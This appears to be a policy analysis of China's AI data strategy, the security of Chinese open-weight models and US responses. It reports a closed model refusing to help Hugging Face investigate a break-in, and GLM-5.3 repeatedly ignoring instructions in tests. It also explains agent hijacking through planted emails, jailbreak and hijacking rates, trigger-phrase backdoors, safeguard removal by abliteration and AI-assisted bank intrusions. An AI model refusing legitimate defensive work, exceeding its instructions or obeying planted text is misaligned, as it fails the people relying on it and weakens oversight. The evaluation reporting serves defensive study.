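| 2020 | Party and government declare data a factor of production, alongside land, labour, capital and technology |
| 2021 | Data Security Law sets rules for handling data and calls for data exchanges |
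| 2022 | "Data Twenty Articles" set out rights to hold, use and trade data |
| 2023 | Government creates the National Data Administration |
| 2024 | Companies may record data as assets on their balance sheets |

The National Data Administration sets standards and is supposed to create a single national market for data. It works with 26 ministries to produce data sets for particular industries, and promotes an "AI-Ready" standard that grades data sets partly on whether they measurably improve a model. Its director, Liu Liehong, reported more than 500 petabytes (500 million gigabytes) of high-quality data sets by September 2025. That figure measures volume, which could include many nearly identical pictures of good parts from one factory's cameras.

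The balance-sheet rules give companies a financial reason to organise their data. If a manufacturer spends 2 million yuan on collecting and labelling pictures, international and American accounting rules count the whole sum as an expense, which lowers that year's profit. Under the Chinese rules, the company can instead record the pictures as an asset worth 2 million yuan, classed as inventory if it plans to sell them or as an intangible asset if it plans to use or license them. It then reports a higher profit that year, whether or not the pictures ever improve a model.

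By December 2025, 136 companies on China's stock exchanges had recorded data worth 3.8 billion yuan, an average of about 28 million yuan ($4 million) each. Telecom companies and the AI company iFlytek had some of the largest holdings. Another 417 unlisted companies had recorded data assets by March 2026, and more than 300 of them belonged to local governments. Commission staff note that such companies had a clear reason to improve the ratio of their assets to their debts. Companies close to the state have therefore been the main users of the rules, and the totals provide little information about private manufacturers.

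By May 2026, borrowers had sold 20 billion yuan of securities nominally backed by data, but most relied on other income to repay investors. The first security to rely on data alone was issued that month for 532 million yuan, with a guarantee from a state-owned financial company. In June, regulators stopped approving new data-backed securities. They objected to poor checks on borrowers and to local governments' financing companies using the securities to get around debt limits.

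### Whether one company's data reach another company's model

Government-run data exchanges are Beijing's main answer to this problem. On an exchange, a company lists its data, buyers can compare products and prices, and other firms clean and value the data and check that the sale is legal. Twenty-four exchanges agreed in 2024 to use common names and procedures. According to Liu, exchanges, infrastructure operators and data merchants were offering more than 13,000 products and services by the end of 2025.

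Data exchanges' share of all data transactions in China rose from under 5% in 2021 to around 20% in 2024, but this includes deals that companies only registered with an exchange. The exchanges in Guiyang, Shenzhen, Shanghai and Beijing together handled about 10 billion yuan in trades in 2023, while estimates of the whole Chinese data market exceed 200 billion yuan a year. Government agencies and state-owned companies sold most of the data on the Guiyang exchange, the country's oldest.

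Commission staff conclude that the exchanges have not solved the problem of trust. Many of the data sets duplicate each other or are low quality, and companies still prefer to deal directly with a partner. Private technology companies regard their data as a competitive advantage and are wary of state-led exchanges, especially since the government began its crackdown on the industry in 2020. Manufacturers have similar reasons for caution, because pictures of defective parts could show a competitor how often a process fails or give a customer grounds to demand a lower price.

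Diane Staheli, a senior researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre, gave a different account at the commission's 30 April 2026 hearing, *Taking a Bigger Byte* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2026). In *Chinese Data Strategy and Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Staheli (2026) argued that large Chinese companies and research institutes "can be compelled, whether formally or informally, to pool datasets", while American companies treat data as private property. Beijing may well have that power. But the commission's staff found four months later that Chinese companies were also guarding their data, so the government does not seem to have used its power widely on commercial data.

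The law also makes data harder to share and sell. Restrictions on personal data limit what apps such as WeChat and Alipay can share with other developers. They matter less for a picture of a car door than for a video of the workers fitting it. Regulators classify some industrial data as "important" or "core". Under guidelines that the Shanghai exchange published in 2023, a seller of important data needs a security assessment and official consent before transferring them. Chinese policy grants rights to hold and use data but no clear right to own them, so a company can't be sure that a business built on selling data will last. In July 2026 the National Data Administration issued trial guidelines for registering the existing rights.

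China publishes plenty of data openly, but most of it does not come from factories. Chinese local and provincial governments had put 478,205 data sets online by 2025, against about 364,000 on the US government's site in August 2026. A survey of the Chinese platforms found that 85% of the data was incomplete in 2023. The successful examples that officials publicise include mapping services and a system in Wuhan that uses traffic data to speed up deliveries of medicines. These draw on public records and do not depend on factories pooling their data.

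Factory data might spread more easily through suppliers. A company that installs inspection cameras in hundreds of factories could ask for the right to train on all their pictures, then sell them a better model. Each factory would benefit without handing its pictures directly to a competitor. Large manufacturers can similarly pool data from their own plants. China has many large suppliers and manufacturers, but so do Germany, Japan and the United States, and Luong offers no evidence that the Chinese ones pool more data.

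### Whether factory data improve general models

Sharing factory data would help only if the data were useful elsewhere. Pictures of cracked metal parts may help a factory that makes similar parts, but they are little use to a factory that sews shirts and even less use to a model that writes software.

Staheli told the commission that data from the physical world could nevertheless help the next generation of large language models. If companies connect these models to machines, each action can become an example labelled with its result, such as whether a robot completed a task, a delivery route caused delays, or an inspection caught a defect. The model can then learn from these results through reinforcement learning, much as it learns to program by running its own code. Staheli expects this to make models more reliable and better at handling rare cases.

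It is a sensible account of what might happen, and Staheli writes only that such data "could become" an advantage. But it isn't independent support for the second loop, because Staheli's source for the loop is *Two Loops* itself. Staheli names programming, software agents and robotics as fields already gaining from this kind of data. For programming and software agents, a laboratory can create thousands of practice environments on its own computers and doesn't need a factory. Only robotics clearly favours a country with a lot of machinery.

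Several leading Chinese scientists also believe that AI must learn from the physical world. Mu-ming Poo of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argues that language models need contact with it to develop a "world model", an internal picture of how physical things behave. Researchers at Tsinghua University describe a robot in which a language model interprets images and sounds, divides a task into steps and turns the steps into movements. The results then refine the world model. Tsinghua is a centre of this work, with 43 papers on AI for machines between 2022 and September 2025 and 18 companies founded by 2025. Luong takes these views as a sign that China may have another route to very capable general AI. The views show what Chinese researchers are trying to do, but Luong cites no case in which factory or robot data made a general model better at other kinds of task.

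The usual reason to expect such a benefit is that text for training models is running out. Epoch AI estimates that leading American companies may use up the supply of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. The mathematician Weinan E of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued in September 2025 that progress would depend more on good and varied data than on larger models. A shortage of text would make private data more valuable in general, but a year of temperature readings from a furnace can't replace a large body of written text. Company documents, scientific records and customers' conversations with chatbots are closer to what general models already learn from, and American companies have plenty of these.

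Chinese developers are also short of good text, which factories can't supply. Tang Jie of Z.ai called China's high-quality data scattered and a leading bottleneck for Chinese models. Censors keep deleting Chinese web pages, and foreign suppliers may block Chinese users. Beijing is responding in part by building up Chinese-language data, which the National Data Administration says make up 60 to 80% of the training data for most domestic models. *Why data may become China's most durable advantage in the AI race* (Chen 2026) reported that this had emerged as a "more winnable" contest while American restrictions limit China's access to technology. An advantage in Chinese text would be valuable in China, but it is unrelated to manufacturing.

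The commission has continued to write about data since March, and the press has again reported its work in stronger terms than the evidence supports. The August brief repeats the argument that factories and robots give China a pool of useful data, and refers readers to *Two Loops* for more. The headline of Laurie Chen's Reuters story about the brief, *US advisory body says China's data dominance gives it AI advantage* (2026), presents the advantage as a fact, while the story's first sentence says that China's policy "could potentially" produce one. The commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published in November, has a chapter on data titled "Collect, Steal, Buy, Fuse, Monetize", which covers far more than the second loop. The August brief had said the annual report would also cover hacking foreign data and storing encrypted data to decrypt later.

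A fairly simple experiment could test the core of Luong's argument. Engineers could fine-tune one copy of a Qwen model on pictures from a single factory and another on pictures from 50 factories, then try both in a factory new to both. If the second copy did much better, a country that persuaded its manufacturers to share data would have something valuable. If the two did about equally well after a week of fine-tuning on pictures from the new factory, a manufacturer anywhere could catch up using its own cameras and a free model. Neither Luong nor Staheli cites such a comparison.

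## Security, censorship and dependence

A company that runs a Chinese open model on its own machines sends no data to the developer, and nobody in China can switch the model off. But the company does take on any weaknesses and political slant in the weights, which vary a good deal between models. In US government tests, DeepSeek's 2025 models were much easier to manipulate than American ones, but Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, held up far better against similar attacks. Criminals can also download the newest Chinese models, which endangers people who never chose to use them.

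Warnings about Chinese AI often combine risks that come from different places:

| Risk | Chinese company's own app or paid service | Chinese weights on the user's machines | Open models from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exposure | The company receives every request | The developer receives nothing | The developer receives nothing |
| Weak or altered behaviour | Possible, and the company can change the model at any time | Possible, but the model stays the same until the user changes it | Possible |
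| Chinese political censorship | In the model and perhaps in added filters | In the model only | Unlikely, unless the model derives from a Chinese one |
| Misuse by criminals | The company can watch for it and close accounts | The developer can't stop it | The developer can't stop it |

### Where the data go

DeepSeek's app sends what users type to DeepSeek's servers, just as ChatGPT sends it to OpenAI's. DeepSeek said in its 2025 privacy policy that it stored personal data in China, where the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to assist the intelligence services. If a bank employee pastes a customer's loan application into the app, the Chinese government could therefore obtain it.

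Downloaded weights can't send data anywhere, and users can run them with their own software on a computer with no internet connection. The American Action Forum reports that AT&T cited greater control over its data as one reason for using open models. If a company rents a Chinese open model from an American host such as Fireworks AI, the host receives the company's data, but the Chinese developer doesn't.

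eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that users who run a model themselves also have to protect it by controlling access, keeping logs, monitoring the model and testing it for weaknesses. A company that does this badly can lose data through a model from any country. Some older file formats for weights can also contain code that runs when someone opens the file, so a careful company uses a format that stores only numbers.

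### Hijacked agents

A model that never contacts its developer can still give data away if it works as an agent and reads material from strangers. For example, an agent may be summarising an employee's inbox when it reads an email containing an instruction to send the employee's password to an outside address. A well-trained agent treats the instruction as part of the text to summarise, but a badly trained one obeys it. Researchers call this agent hijacking, and it works the same way whether the agent runs on servers in Beijing or on the company's own.

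The best-known test of Chinese models on this point comes from CAISI, part of the US standards institute NIST. In an evaluation published in September 2025 and summarised in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its later version R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-OSS and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 sets of tests, including private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies.

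Agents based on DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most secure of the three models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents based on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, downloaded and ran harmful software, and handed over login details. A company can't work out from the ratio alone how often this would happen, because rates of 12% for DeepSeek and 1% for the American models would give the same ratio as 60% and 5%.

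CAISI also tested jailbreaking, in which a user words a request so that the model answers something it would normally refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This matters most for companies that offer a chatbot to the public, and less for those that use a model internally for tasks like sorting invoices, because their employees have little reason to trick it.

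The Trump administration wanted results of this kind. In its AI Action Plan, it had told CAISI to look for security flaws and foreign influence in the models of America's adversaries, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the findings showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But the differences are too large to be explained by a slightly unfair choice of tests. A better objection is that three of the four American models were closed, so the comparison was partly between open and closed models. NIST's summary gives a single figure for the American models, without separate results for GPT-OSS, the open one.

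### Newer Chinese models

Not every Chinese model showed this weakness. In July 2026, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. For each combination of four malicious tasks and the three kinds of material, CAISI chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks against the model and used it in the real test. None of the chosen attacks succeeded.

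CAISI then let an automated system invent new attacks and improve them over many attempts. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open models in the test but fewer than the closed American ones. This part covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, so it is weaker evidence than the first part. It is still relevant to a company choosing between models, because a determined attacker would also keep trying.

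Z.ai's model resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek's, even though Z.ai works under the same government and has fewer chips than its American rivals. This counts against a popular explanation for DeepSeek's poor results. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* argued that DeepSeek had sacrificed security to the Communist Party's desire for speed and influence. DeepSeek may instead have put less work than Z.ai into training its model to resist hijacking.

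CAISI's test was more trustworthy because the models were open. CAISI downloaded the weights of the Z.ai and DeepSeek models and ran them on its own servers, so neither company could watch the test or secretly give the testers a safer version. CAISI warned that the companies' own paid services might behave differently. A company that plans to use one of those services can't rely on CAISI's results and has to test the service separately, preferably more than once, because the developer can change the model behind it.

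### Whether anyone has planted a backdoor

An agent that obeys a stranger's email may just be badly trained, whereas a backdoor would be deliberate. A developer would train the model to behave normally until it met a particular phrase, and then to do something harmful, such as write insecure code. The tests of DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 measured ordinary weaknesses, so their results, good or bad, don't show whether a backdoor exists.

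As supporters of open models point out, anyone can inspect the weights. But nobody can read a trillion weights and see what the model will do, as a programmer can with the source code of an ordinary program. Without the training data, outsiders also can't look for the examples that taught a model a secret behaviour.

Testing can't rule out a backdoor. A secret phrase could trigger it, and six words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10²⁸ phrases, too many to test. The House Homeland Security Committee reasonably warns that Chinese models may differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". But the warning applies equally to models from any other country, and it isn't evidence that a Chinese developer has planted a backdoor.

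Backdoors are easier to search for in a model with open weights than in a closed one, because researchers everywhere can examine the same unchanging file, measure what happens inside it and compare results. A company can also limit the damage from a backdoor it hasn't found by running the model on a machine with no internet connection. An attacker would then have to get the secret phrase that triggers the backdoor into the model's input and get something useful out. That is very hard if the model only sorts pictures of car parts, and much easier if it reads emails from the public and writes software.

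### Censorship and political slant

Chinese rules require AI services for the public to uphold the state's "core socialist values", and developers train their models with this in mind. A company's app can also add a filter that blocks or deletes an answer after the model has written it. The filter doesn't come with the weights, so a downloaded model may answer questions that the app refuses. But it keeps whatever the developer trained into it.

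CAISI's 2025 evaluation tested models on politically sensitive questions, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated such narratives on 5% of the questions when asked in English and 12% when asked in Chinese, according to Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025).

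The higher rate in Chinese may come partly from the training text, since Chinese censors have spent decades deleting web pages that contradict the official account. If so, American models trained on Chinese web pages would pick up some of the same slant. Because the rate differs by language, an American company could also test a model in English, find little wrong with it, and then give its Chinese-speaking customers noticeably worse answers.

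How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. If one in 1,000 of the questions to Airbnb's Qwen assistant were politically sensitive, and Qwen did as badly in English as DeepSeek's V3.1, about four of its 80,000 daily exchanges would contain a misleading political answer. A school that used the same model to teach the history of Taiwan would run into the problem every day. The figures describe only one company's model, from 2025. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 didn't test for political slant, so it can't show whether political slant has improved along with security.

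Ordinary fine-tuning probably leaves most of the slant in place. If a company fine-tunes a model on thousands of customer complaints, none of them about Tibet or the Tiananmen massacre, the training doesn't push the model's answers on those subjects in a new direction. A fine-tuned model sold under an American name could therefore still give the Chinese government's account of them.

Deliberate retraining can do much more. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to answer questions the original avoided. Refusals are easier to remove than omissions because the developer can see them and test whether they are gone. A fluent answer that omits inconvenient facts is harder to notice, and the developer has to know the subject to correct it. A company concerned about this can ask the model the same questions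 in several languages before and after fine-tuning. It would also need to write its own questions on other subjects, because CAISI tested only for the Communist Party's narratives.

### Capable open models in the hands of attackers

On 17 September 2026 CAISI called Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. GLM-5.3 was still several months behind the best closed models, but a model doesn't have to be the best to help a criminal break into a badly protected company.

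The House Homeland Security Committee writes that anyone can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The same is broadly true of open models from every country. CAISI notes that users who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, for instance by abliteration, which suppresses the internal activity that makes a model refuse. The developer of a closed model can also check requests with separate programs and close the accounts of customers who seem to be planning attacks. Neither protection comes with a downloaded model, so OpenAI's GPT-OSS has the same problem as GLM-5.3, though GLM-5.3 is more worrying because it is better at the tasks an attacker would use it for.

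Chinese developers have also built rather weak safeguards to begin with. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved attacking flawed software without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. Moonshot's Kimi K3 attempted attacks just as readily in tests by UK AISI and CAISI. In one of ten attempts, it completed an attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, although nobody was defending the network.

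Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so they had an interest in the comparison. Their figures matter mainly for people who use GLM-5.3 through somebody else's service, because a criminal with a copy of the weights can remove the safeguards altogether.

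Irregular, a company that tests AI security, tried GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multistage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions. That is also a risk to legitimate users, since a security team might tell an agent to examine one server and the agent might go on to another.

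Z.ai knew about the danger and said when it announced GLM-5.3 in August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic had responded to a similar problem by giving its Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Two weeks is too short for much of that work, and a developer can't take weights back once people have copied them.

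Fasano and colleagues accept that open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used a Z.ai model to investigate a break-in at the company after a closed model had refused to help. The American Action Forum argues that evidence of the additional risk from open models is limited and in some cases speculative. The tests make the risk look considerably less speculative, but they don't measure how many attacks open models cause or help prevent.

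### The breaches in South Korea

In the most serious real case, intruders broke into South Korean financial companies in the autumn of 2026. By 14 October, regulators had counted 16 affected companies, including four banks, and about 100,000 exposed records, according to Park (2026), in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*. The records included names, contact details and national registration numbers, but regulators had found no evidence that the intruders obtained account or card numbers.

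The American security company CrowdStrike concluded that the attacker had used a Chinese-made program for testing network security, mainly with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that the attacker also used GLM-5.3 and an American model, xAI's Grok 4.6, through Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. CrowdStrike thought the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money. The police had not identified the attacker or established whether one person or a group was responsible.

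The House Homeland Security Committee treats the breaches as "an early warning" about Chinese open models. The breaches are at least good evidence that criminals use such models against real targets, but weaker evidence against open release. DeepSeek and Z.ai also sell access to their models, so an attacker could have used either company's without downloading anything. American products were also involved. CrowdStrike's account gives no indication that DeepSeek or Z.ai took part in the attacks.

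South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said that AI had made hacking easy "even without specialized skills" (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). He may be right, but inspectors also found security deficiencies at 130 of 555 financial companies, including missing updates and no monitoring at night. An experienced hacker might have broken into some of these companies without AI, though perhaps not into 16 of them within a few weeks.

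### The joint advisory on distillation

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese AI companies of distillation. The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had systematically extracted the abilities of American models, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said the companies had taken billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

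The agencies went further than Anthropic had in February, calling distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. As with Anthropic's figures, the amount of text is too small to explain the base models, though it could matter a good deal in the later stages of training. The Chinese embassy had called a similar White House accusation in April "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

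The accusation in the security advisory that names six Chinese companies is about how they built their models, and the victims are American developers. The advisory can easily be mistaken for a warning against using the models. A copy of Qwen on a factory computer is no more likely to leak data because Alibaba trained it on Claude's answers. Copying may affect safety indirectly, since a laboratory that copies a closed model's answers doesn't get the separate programs that the model's American developer uses to block dangerous requests.

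### How far the comparison with Huawei holds

The chairmen of the two House committees compare Chinese open models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but American carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. The chairmen see the same pattern in DJI's drones, which police forces, farmers and power companies already relied on when Washington restricted new models in December 2025.

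The commercial side of the comparison is sound. Companies choose Chinese models for their price and performance, and individual buyers have little reason to consider national security. Smalley quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, who expects companies to keep ignoring security "in pursuit of a lower front end cost".

The technical side of the comparison with Huawei is much weaker. Huawei's equipment carries other people's calls and data and needs software updates from Huawei for years, and each update gives the company a chance to change what the equipment does. A downloaded model needs no updates, and Alibaba can't reach the copy of its model on Airbnb's servers. DeepSeek's app and paid service are closer to the Huawei case because they stay connected to a company under Chinese law.

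Replacing a model also costs far less than rebuilding a mobile network, because no one has to remove equipment from towers. A company that has fine-tuned a model must pay to repeat that work on the new one and test the result. DoorDash estimates that even its hardest case would take six months at most.

The chairmen point out that the models are worse than Huawei radios in one respect, because an inspector can find a radio by looking for it, while a Chinese base model can be hidden inside an American product such as Composer 2. If someone discovered a serious flaw in Kimi K2.5, many of the affected companies might not know they were using the model.

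### What users lose if the releases stop

If Beijing banned new open releases, customers of the companies' own services might lose access, depending on the terms of the ban. Existing copies of the models would keep working, so American hosts could keep selling access to them and scientists could repeat their old experiments, but these users would not get the companies' next models.

That loss would start small and grow. In CAISI's comparison from the spring of 2026, a lead of eight months gave the best American model about 14 times DeepSeek-V4-Pro's odds of solving a task. If the American frontier kept moving at that pace, a model that stood still would fall behind by this much in a year:

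Ratio of the odds after 12 months = 14^(12/8) ≈ 52

On a task that the old model solved half the time, a frontier model a year later would succeed about 98% of the time. Users of a frozen Chinese model would start behind the frontier and fall this much further behind in a year. That would be a serious problem within months for a company like Cursor, which competes with the makers of the best closed models. But Airbnb could keep using the same Qwen model to summarise support calls for years, because the calls don't get harder to summarise.

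Losing access to future Chinese models would hurt companies only to the extent that those models are better than the best alternatives. For small models that gap could be large, since no other developer offers a range as popular as Qwen. The alternatives might improve if Chinese companies stopped releasing open models, because American developers would face less competition from free models. Even without a ban, companies might face higher costs because some Chinese developers have begun to write stricter licences.

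Developers have been through something similar before, when most of those who wanted something newer than Llama or Mistral's early models moved to Qwen. They could switch because another company was publishing good models at the time, and their move shows that habit alone doesn't keep developers on the same models for long.

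## How Washington and American companies have responded

Washington has not banned Chinese open models. Since March 2026 it has tightened chip controls, tested several Chinese models and accused their developers of copying American ones. In November two House committees and the full commission proposed limits on using Chinese models in sensitive work, which Congress would have to pass into law. American companies have published open models of their own, but none has a following close to Qwen's. Luong's most distinctive idea, that the government should help American industry adopt AI, seems to have had the least effect.

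### What Luong asked Congress to consider

Luong's suggestions follow from the complaint that American policy responds to only one of the two loops and does little to help factories and logistics firms use AI.

One suggestion is that Congress direct the standards institute NIST or the White House's science office to work on interoperability, the ability of different AI systems to work together. For example, a standard could specify how an AI agent requests a part number from a warehouse database, so that the warehouse could replace Qwen with another model without rewriting its software. Luong fears that the formats used by Chinese models will otherwise become the default. That danger seems distant, because developers can run Qwen with PyTorch, a programming tool from Meta. Luong's appendix also describes how Baidu and Huawei built rivals to such American tools, which they would have had little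 need to do if Chinese tools were already the standard.

Luong would extend the Genesis Mission to industry or create a similar programme for it. President Trump launched the mission by executive order in November 2025 to bring together 17 national laboratories with companies and universities. It includes 14 projects on robotics and automated laboratories, but it focuses on science, not manufacturing. Luong argues that other federal support, from the CHIPS Act to National Science Foundation grants, has favoured frontier models over practical use. The CHIPS Act is a poor example, because a computer that inspects car doors also needs chips. Luong makes a better point about training, asking whether American schools and vocational courses produce enough people who can fine-tune a model and spot its errors. A manufacturer needs such people even if it can download Qwen for free.

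The proposal for data reciprocity responds to a real imbalance. China restricts access to Hugging Face and limits the data that may leave the country, while Chinese developers publish on Hugging Face and benefit from comments by users worldwide. Congress could in theory let American platforms host Chinese models only if Beijing eased its restrictions in return. But Alibaba could send American users to its own site, ModelScope, and American researchers would lose much of the information they now get from Hugging Face about how people use the models. A transparency rule, such as requiring developers to describe their training data, would at least produce some information.

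Of the possible responses, better measurement would cost the least. Officials can look up downloads and test scores, but not how many hospitals or factories run a given model. A yearly survey of companies would have been a much better source than one investor's guess about start-ups.

### Open models from American companies

In August 2025 OpenAI published two open-weight models, its first since GPT-2. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had admitted that the company was "on the wrong side of history" about openness. The larger model, GPT-OSS 120B, became one of the most popular open models of its size, but on Epoch AI's combined scale it scored below an Alibaba model released a month earlier and well below OpenAI's closed GPT-5. OpenAI earns money from GPT-5, so it has good reason to keep its free models less capable.

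Nvidia doesn't have this problem, because it sells chips. In March 2026 it released Nemotron 3, an open-weight model for complex agents that runs on Nvidia's hardware. Companies that run the model themselves need more of that hardware. But they need it just as much if they run Qwen, so Nvidia has a strong reason to support open models and a weaker one to make sure American models win.

Meta, by contrast, moved away from open models. In April 2025 it released two versions of Llama 4, Scout and Maverick, but held back the most powerful, Behemoth. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg reportedly said that Meta would not openly release models capable of superintelligence, and by the end of the year the company was reportedly planning a closed successor. Luong writes that the change contributed to the departure of Yann LeCun, one of Meta's most prominent scientists. The ATOM project and an industry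 group called the AI Alliance are trying to build up other American developers, but Luong finds nothing that matches the scale of China's effort.

Later evidence supports that judgement. In the spring of 2026, the newer American developers were still far behind Qwen in downloads. In October, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) described Chinese laboratories as "the global default for open-weight AI". GPT-OSS and Nemotron show that American companies can make open models people want, but these companies have released too few, too seldom, to replace a family with as many sizes as Qwen.

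Developers of closed models have concentrated on making their models harder to copy. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic introduced "preserved thinking", which stops users from altering the earlier part of a conversation. A customer who can rewrite the model's earlier replies can try to steer it into revealing more of its reasoning, which is the most useful material for distillation. Anthropic also strengthened the separation between its older and newer models. These measures don't affect Chinese models that are already public, but they could make the next ones more expensive to train if copying matters as much as Anthropic says.

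### The executive branch

The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan supported open models and treated them as important to American leadership. It proposed national marketplaces for computing power, because large companies keep most of the large chip clusters for themselves. A university team that needs a few hundred chips for a month could then rent them without a long contract. Such a market would help people who adapt models more than people who train very large ones.

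Since then, most of the government's steps have been defensive. CAISI has tested models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, the security agencies have issued their advisory on distillation, and in November the Commerce Department extended the chip controls to rented data centres. Kimi K3's release in July added to the pressure. Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that it had squeezed "a year’s worth of unresolved AI policy debate" into one news cycle.

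Over the following weeks there was talk of adding more Chinese developers to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. CTB with Zhou Zhou reported that by mid-October no more had been added over distillation, and the executive branch had no comprehensive policy on the practice.

Blacklisting would probably achieve less than its supporters hope. Sellers need a licence to send American goods, software or technology to a blacklisted company, but Americans may still use what that company makes. Z.ai was blacklisted in January 2025 and has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Blacklisting Moonshot might make it harder for the company to rent computing from American companies or to negotiate a share of the revenue they earn from Kimi, but it would not remove Kimi from computers that already have it.

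### Congress and the House report

In early September a bill moved forward in Congress that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). A warning can immediately put a company off a Chinese model, but unless there is an American model of similar quality and price, the company will either ignore the warning or pay more for a closed model.

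The House report of 20 November contains the most detailed proposals. The two committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of New York and John Moolenaar of Michigan, wrote it. They drew on the documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, as well as classified briefings and closed meetings with agencies, companies and academics. The report also has a classified annex. According to the House Select Committee on China, the chairmen partly wanted to find out whether American strategy leaves companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

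The report's 12 recommendations fall into five groups. The House Homeland Security Committee gives them these headings:

- Build the American Alternative
- Know What Is Running
- Share Threat Information and Strengthen Defenses
- Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction
- Set Durable Rules and Work with Allies

The committees concluded that Chinese models spread because the United States has no competitive open alternative, yet their report has about one page of proposals for building one and about five pages on threats and defences. Page counts are a crude measure, since a single sentence can propose spending billions, but they suggest that the committees have worked out how to defend against Chinese models in more detail than how to replace them.

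According to Smalley, the committees' recommendations include an American open-weight AI initiative, a standard for where models come from, regular evaluation of Chinese models and an "AI bill of materials", which would list the components in an AI product. The list for Cursor's Composer 2 would have included Kimi K2.5. Such lists would also help with Luong's goal of better measurement, because companies could count the Chinese models in the products they buy.

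The accuracy of such a list depends on the information each supplier passes on. For example, a Canadian company might buy a model from a German firm that merged two models from Hugging Face, one of them a relabelled copy of Qwen. If the person who relabelled it left out the name Qwen, nobody further down the chain is likely to restore it. Large companies with lawyers, whose use matters most, would mostly comply.

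The committees would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The ban's reach would depend on its wording. A narrow rule would stop a contractor from delivering a Qwen-based chatbot to a government agency. A broad one would also stop the contractor's programmers from using Composer 2 to write the agency's software, and perhaps for any other work. Congress took the broad approach with Huawei in a 2018 law, which barred agencies from buying the company's equipment and from signing contracts with companies that used it. A similar law for AI models would require many companies that have not followed the issue to check which models they use.

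### What the full commission recommended

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its annual report two days before the House committees published theirs. One of its ten chapters, "Silicon to Sovereignty", covers China's efforts to control every layer of AI, from chip wafers to model weights. Across the whole report, the commission made 30 recommendations, two more than in 2025, and prioritized ten, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026).

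The commission shares Luong's concern about the spread of Chinese models, but its recommendations treat it mainly as a security problem:

| Subject | Luong, March 2026 | The commission, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese open models | Consider transparency or reciprocity rules on American platforms | Require independent security assessments and time-limited authorisation for designated uses, and better disclosure of origin |
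| Chips | Present controls leave the second loop alone | Make exporters certify that sales to China don't use capacity the United States needs |
| Data | The United States has no programme for turning industrial use into a data asset | Create a "US Data Initiative" and restrict data brokers |
| AI in industry | Extend or copy the Genesis Mission | None among the recommendations that Radio Free Asia describes |

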